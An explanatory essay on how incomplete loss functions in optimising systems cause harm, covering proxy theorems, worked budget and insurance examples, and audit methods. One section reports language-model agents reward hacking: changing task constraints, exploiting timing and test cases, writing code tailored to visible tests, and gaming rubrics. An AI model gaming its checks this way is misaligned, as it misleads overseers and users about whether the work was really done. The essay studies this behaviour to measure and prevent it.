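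Even a settled objective may need to change. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) argues that advice to a decision-maker is legitimate only if its justification is provisional and convinces the people it is meant for, and if those giving the advice actively seek many different counterarguments. A designer could meet part of this standard by giving the weights an expiry date, after which the system stops until someone renews them. But people plan around a system, and the families who moved house to improve their children's driving scores would not get their money back when the state changed the formula.

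### What human discretion leaves out

Officials and judges omit many of the same considerations, and their decisions may also be biased or inconsistent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and also discuss the faults of ordinary written rules, which often serve vague goals and may never be evaluated. Well-organised groups can also get their own category added to the rules, as when a programme gives special help to veterans.

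An explicit loss is easier to inspect than a judge's reasoning, as in Coyle's bail example. Wang and colleagues agree that formal scoring can make discrimination easier to see, and they credit the investigation of COMPAS with giving people a new way to understand racism in criminal justice.

Wang and colleagues question an argument from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that many policy problems need only a good prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, because carrying one doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues found no real policy problem that works this way. Higher bail, for example, can make a defendant more likely to reoffend, so the decision changes the outcome that the system predicts.

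Even a simple model can make an objective explicit. Wang and colleagues report that simple formulas that people can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. A model with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137. A claimant can check a short table of points, find any mistake in her score and argue about the points themselves, which makes reasons and appeals much easier to provide.

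When nobody can rank applicants accurately, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among those who meet a minimum standard. A college could use one to choose among qualified applicants without claiming to know who will do best. A lottery would be a poor way to set bail, because defendants in the same position should get the same treatment.

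## Finding the gaps before and after optimisation

Most systems that minimise a loss search for the best score, and the harm from anything the loss omits can grow as they search harder. A flaw in scoring can't do much damage at a college that holds a lottery among qualified applicants, because the college never searches for the best score.

### How a small omission grows

Suppose a council has 100 units of money to divide between buses and parks. Both have diminishing returns, and the value of a split is √buses + √parks. The council's planning system has a loss that counts only buses, so it maximises √buses. It starts from last year's budget and moves money a little at a time.

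| Buses | Parks | Score the system sees | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Until the split is even, the score and the true value rise together, so a council that ran a short trial would see no problem. After that, each transfer adds less to the value of buses and takes more from the value of parks, until the last unit adds 0.05 and takes 1. The system still makes that transfer because parks have no weight in its loss function.

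With a square root, the value stops falling at 10 because parks can't have less than nothing, and having nothing is worth zero. With a logarithm, the value can keep falling without limit. If the value of a split is the natural logarithm of buses plus that of parks, an even split is worth 7.8 and a 99-to-1 split is worth 4.6. Leaving parks with 0.0001 units gives −4.6, and every further tenfold cut takes off another 2.3. A square root suits goods that people can live without, and a logarithm suits essentials such as clean water.

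### The theorem on omitted features

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, people value several features of the world, each with a lowest possible level. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. The designer gives the system a proxy that covers only some of the features, and the system improves the proxy as far as it can.

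Their first result is that if the system settles at a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest level there. The proof is that if parks still had some money, the system could raise its score by moving a little of it to buses, so it wouldn't have settled yet.

The second result says when this is disastrous. True value eventually falls below any level you care to name if two conditions hold:

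- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unaffordable or bad. Diminishing returns are the usual reason.
- At least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, the designer's choice of features and the optimisation algorithm make no difference, as long as something is missing and the optimisation continues.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that ranks posts. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four features, and because attention is limited, their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best mix gives each feature 5, for a total of 20. A system that counts only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and lets the others fall to zero, for a total of about 14. In their simulation, every pair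 of features they tried as a proxy eventually left people worse off than at the start.

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published a summary of its reviews, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), which records a doubt about how far the results apply to real settings. That doubt is reasonable, because the theorem describes where optimisation ends up but gives no estimate of how soon it gets there. A real system may run out of time, data or control long before parks lose all their money.

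### When an incomplete loss is safe enough

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first result but thinks the conditions for the second are both too weak and too strong. They are too weak because the harm depends on how low the omitted features can fall, and in practice that minimum may be high. They are too strong because they exclude any measure of value that has a worst possible level, and proxies can clearly fail under those measures too.

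Neth proposes two simpler conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", at least one omitted feature is above its lowest level in the best achievable state, so a system that drives all omitted features to their lowest levels cannot reach that state. Under "Actual Balance", some omitted feature is above its lowest level today, and any achievable state in which that feature is at its lowest level would be worse than today. If this condition holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if nobody had built the system.

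Both conditions hold if the council starts with an even split. Suppose instead that it spends 20 on buses and 20 on parks and leaves the other 60 unspent, which is worth 8.9. The system ends up giving all 100 to buses, which is worth 10. That is 4.1 below the best split, so Actual Balance fails, but 1.1 above the status quo, so Minimal Balance holds and the council is better off with the flawed system than with none. It would do better still to include parks in the loss, provided that measuring them properly reduces the total value by less than 4.1.

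An agency can apply Actual Balance without mathematics by asking whether people would give up all of something for the best possible score on everything in the loss. If residents would refuse to give up all their sleep for the fastest possible ambulances, a loss that omits sleep is unsafe to optimise without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose making a proxy safe by holding the omitted features constant. If the system could spend only the idle 60 units, every gain for buses would be a real gain. But the designer has to know which features to hold constant, and some may have been omitted because nobody thought of them. Other researchers limit the amount of optimisation, an approach that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* traces through several papers.

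### Choosing the best of many strategies

The council's system moved steadily in one direction. Many systems instead compare thousands of options and pick the one with the best score, so an omission from the score causes harm by changing which option they pick.

Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020) use the example of insurance pricing in *An unethical optimization principle*. In 2018 a British newspaper reported that several insurers quoted higher premiums to a fictitious driver called Mohammed Smith than to one called John Smith, with all other details identical. A pricing program that counts only expected profit may leave out the fines and lost customers that could follow. Strategies that risk such penalties therefore look better than they are, and more of them reach the top of the program's ranking.

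Beale and colleagues measure the effect with an "unethical odds ratio":

odds ratio = odds that the chosen strategy is unethical ÷ odds that a random strategy is unethical

If 5% of the available strategies are unethical, the odds that a random one is unethical are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. With an odds ratio of 10, the odds for the chosen strategy are about 0.53, a probability of 0.53 ÷ 1.53, or about 34%. Reducing the unethical share to 1% would still leave a probability of about 9%.

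The preprint *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) reports a simulation in which a program picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 strategies, 10% of them unethical. The table shows how often the chosen strategy was unethical. Scores in the first column of results follow a normal distribution, where extreme values are very rare, while the second column uses a distribution where they are more common. Ethical strategies' scores have a spread of about 1.

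| Advantage of unethical strategies | Normal distribution | More extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| Average score 0.5 higher | 41.4% | 20.4% |
| Scores 20% more spread out | 54.0% | 33.7% |
| Both | 86.8% | 50.1% |

The 86.8% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 59. When extreme scores are common, luck more often decides the winner, so a small unfair advantage has less effect.

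Under a normal distribution, the odds ratio keeps growing as the program considers more strategies, and the one it selects eventually becomes almost certain to be unethical. If extreme values are common enough, the ratio levels off. A faster computer can therefore make a flawed loss more dangerous by considering more strategies, even if the loss and the share of unethical strategies stay the same.

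Beale and colleagues call a strategy unethical if it carries a risk of a penalty such as a fine or boycott. By that definition, cheating people who will never find out does not count as unethical. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on the definition, and it applies to any harm that raises the score and is missing from the loss. The main simplification is treating strategies as independent draws, although similar strategies usually have similar scores. Beale and colleagues warn against trusting precise estimates of the ratio.

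### Models that exploit their scores

Evidence is growing of how often trained models exploit the way people score them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests language-model agents that use software tools. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which tried to pass some tasks by changing their constraints. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks, so a high score didn't require cheating. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 exploited time measurements and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited test cases.

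*OWE-Bench* (2026) found fewer attempts on long engineering tasks. Reviewers checked 2,912 trials by fourteen models and found an attempt in 38 of them, or 1.3%. Argon had the highest rate of any model, at 5.3%. It wrote special code for the functions it could see in a task, and that code failed on checks it couldn't see. Only eight of the 38 attempts earned any points.

The eight successes in nearly 3,000 trials hardly changed the models' scores. They would be more serious during training, because training makes whatever earns a reward more common.

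These percentages shouldn't be averaged into one rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, explains that each depends on the tasks and the software around the model. It recommends that researchers report how many independent runs they did, whether the model could inspect the tests, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

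Evidence about written criteria is more relevant to ethical loss functions. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a finding by Mahmoud and colleagues that models learn to satisfy the letter of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers falls. It also cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who trained models on a learned reward and scored them with a more accurate one. Beyond a certain point, more training lowered the more accurate score, much as more money for buses lowered the true value of the budget. Neither study measured harm to people, but a model that can satisfy the wording of a quality criterion without the substance could presumably do the same with a courtesy or privacy criterion.

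### Listing losses with the people affected

An audit can start before there is a system to test. Cody, Freeman and Beling (2024), in *On the role of loss-driven systems analysis in assessing AI ethics*, recommend a method from safety engineering called systems-theoretic process analysis. It starts from the losses people want to avoid, such as a death or a breach of privacy, and works backwards to the conditions that could cause them. Cody and colleagues want the analysis to extend beyond the model to the systems and processes around it, and to produce testable requirements.

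The transport agency that wanted faster ambulances could have used this method. If it had asked people along the affected roads, someone on the housing estate would probably have named lost sleep as a loss. The analysts would have traced the lost sleep to lorries on the estate's road at night, and the lorries to a traffic controller that diverts them there to clear the main road. One testable requirement might be that no more than ten lorries an hour pass the estate on any simulated night. Another might be a telephone line that residents can use when the simulation turns out to be wrong.

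Meeting with the people a system will affect is the audit check most likely to find something nobody has measured, because it starts with people instead of data. It can't show that the list of effects is complete, and people who don't know the system will affect them won't come. It also doesn't settle how to weigh one effect against another, such as lost sleep against faster ambulances.

### Recovering the weights that a system acts on

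Once a system exists, its behaviour gives evidence about its weights, even if the developer keeps them secret. Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, shows how to recover them for a program that makes yes-or-no decisions by comparing a score with a threshold. If the threshold is the best one for the program's loss, a slight change to it should bring no net gain. For a program that diagnoses pneumonia, this gives:

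harm of a false alarm ÷ harm of a missed case = (extra share of sick patients caught ÷ extra share of healthy patients flagged) × (sick patients ÷ healthy patients)

Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have pneumonia. An auditor finds that lowering the threshold slightly would catch another 1% of the sick patients and wrongly flag another 2% of the healthy ones. The formula gives (1 ÷ 2) × (200 ÷ 9,800), or 1/98. Counting patients gives the same ratio, because the change would catch 2 more cases and cause 196 more false alarms. If a program rates the two thresholds as equally good, it treats a missed case as 98 times as bad as a false alarm.

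The implied weight depends on where the program is used. If 1,000 of the 10,000 patients were sick, the same change would catch 10 more cases and cause 180 false alarms. Keeping the same threshold would then imply that a missed case is only 18 times as bad as a false alarm. Bontempi makes a similar point about a self-driving car trained in the Arizona desert. If a driver in crowded Naples accepts the car's driving style, she implicitly puts a lower weight on human life than its designers did.

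Bontempi extends the method to continuous choices such as a car's speed. Driving slightly faster raises the risk of an accident and lowers the risk of being late. If the car's speed is the best one for its loss, the two effects balance:

weight on accidents ÷ weight on lateness = total fall in the risk of lateness ÷ total rise in the risk of an accident

Each total is a sum over the journey. The paper's printed formula instead divides the two effects at each moment and then adds the results, which doesn't follow from the step before it. Suppose going faster raises the accident risk by 1 at each of two moments, and lowers the lateness risk by 1 at the first and 3 at the second. The correct ratio is (1 + 3) ÷ (1 + 1) = 2, but the printed formula gives (1 ÷ 1) + (3 ÷ 1) = 4.

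In a simulation with 20 decision programs, Bontempi reconstructed the ratios he had built in. Auditing a real program is harder. The auditor needs the correct answer for each case and the program's scores, because a record of yes-or-no decisions at one threshold doesn't show what a different threshold would do. The method also assumes that the system is optimal for some loss, so she can mistake poor training for strange values. As with the weights inferred from PROGRESA's ranking, the result depends on which outcomes the analyst includes. An analyst who compares only missed cases with false alarms can't detect a third harm that the program doesn't account for.

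### Checking the worst cases and varying the weights

Averages can hide a harm even when the loss includes it. Craftax agents with similar average returns, for example, had very different worst episodes. An auditor should therefore read the worst cases individually. Beale and colleagues suggest also reading the highest-scoring options, because the system is likely to use these and unethical options are concentrated among them.

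The share of unethical options near the top of the ranking can understate the risk that the optimiser picks one. In the simulation where the top-ranked strategy was unethical 86.8% of the time, only 38.6% of the top 200 strategies were unethical. Tests also miss rare violations. If an auditor finds none in 1,000 random cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 violations in a million decisions.

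Varying the weights shows which decisions depend on a disputed number. Suppose the council adds parks to the loss but is unsure how much weight to give them. The correct weight is 1.

| Weight on parks | Money for parks | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 1 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 80 | 13.4 |

A weight that is half or double the correct one loses about 5% of the achievable value, while leaving parks out loses 29%. In this example, a rough weight is much better than none. Other settings need the same test, such as the year in which the liver score stops counting survival.

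Trying different weights can't show a committee which one is right, or reveal what the formula omits. If the formula leaves out parks, they will lose their money whatever weight the auditor gives buses.

### Optimising harder while watching another measure

The best way to find an omission in a working system may be to over-optimise a test version. The developer trains it for longer than necessary, or lets it search more options, and tracks a measure that the loss doesn't contain. If the loss keeps improving while that measure gets worse, the loss is no longer a good proxy for it.

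*Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for gaps while language models are being trained on rubrics. Every 20 training steps, two graders score the model's answers to questions unlike those in its training. One grader supplies the reward, and the other is a stronger model from a different developer. The paper tracks the gap between their scores and the share of criteria that the first grader accepts and the second rejects. A widening gap suggests that the model is learning to satisfy the first grader specifically. To slow this, the method hides randomly chosen criteria at each step, so the model can't tailor its answers to one fixed rubric.

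The paper acknowledges that its stronger grader can be wrong. Two graders can miss the same problem, and a measure of politeness won't detect a loss of privacy however long the test lasts. Developers also have to keep the measure they use as a check out of training. If they repeatedly choose the version that does best on it, they are optimising for it too, and it gradually loses its value as a check.

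Neth suggests a version for public policy, in which officials optimise a proxy, stop when things get worse, and look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether life is improving, not by how much. Even this is hard to judge, because harm may appear years later or have another cause. For example, a council might blame its budget system for damage to its parks that was caused by a drought.

### Recording the objective and setting a review date

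All these checks need a written record of what the system is supposed to do. The Center for Human-Compatible AI has proposed one such record, called a Reward Report, which documents how an agent and its surroundings change over time. The council's report would state who chose to count buses, why parks were left out, which measure someone is watching, and what result would lead to stopping the system. If the parks later decline, people can tell whether the council chose to accept that or overlooked it.

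A review date gives someone an occasion to act on the record. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular changes to the proxy can produce steady improvement even if every version is incomplete. Their proof requires that the designer include whatever matters most at the time, and that the system not waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. Neth objects that knowing what matters most at each stage requires measuring the things that were too hard to measure in the first place.

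The condition about speed is useful even without the guarantee. If the council's system starts with 20 units for buses, reviewers who check after it has moved 30 units will find the best possible budget, but if they wait until it has moved 80, they will find no money left for parks. The right interval therefore depends on how fast the system makes changes, and an annual review may be far too slow for software that updates every night. Even with a record and regular reviews, people may not read the record, and reviewers who wrote the loss themselves may repeat their original oversight.

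### Why no benchmark can certify a system as ethical

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no standard test can replace this work. A benchmark combines a dataset with a scoring method, and it needs correct answers to score against. For ethics, those answers would have to be moral facts. Philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist, so a developer can't simply assume that a dataset contains them.

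Many proposed tests use moral dilemmas, such as whether a car should hit five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. Philosophers design these dilemmas to expose disagreements between theories, so the dilemmas have no agreed right answer. The Moral Machine Experiment, an online game, collected people's choices in such cases. Matching those choices shows only that a car agrees with the average player's opinion. LaCroix and Luccioni worry that a company could still advertise a high score on such a test as proof that its car is more ethical than a competitor's, and win unearned trust.

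They add that a benchmark would fail even if there were moral facts, because the world contains too many rare situations for any dataset to cover. This second argument proves less than the first. It shows that a benchmark can't guarantee good conduct, but a benchmark may still measure some of it. Tests of aircraft and medicines also miss rare situations, and regulators still learn from them.

LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because that forces developers to state which values they mean and whose they are. Their objection to talking about ethics does not rule out testing a system against a stated policy. An engineer can measure how often a car exceeds a published limit on risk without taking any position on moral facts, as long as the engineer reports which policy was tested and who chose it.
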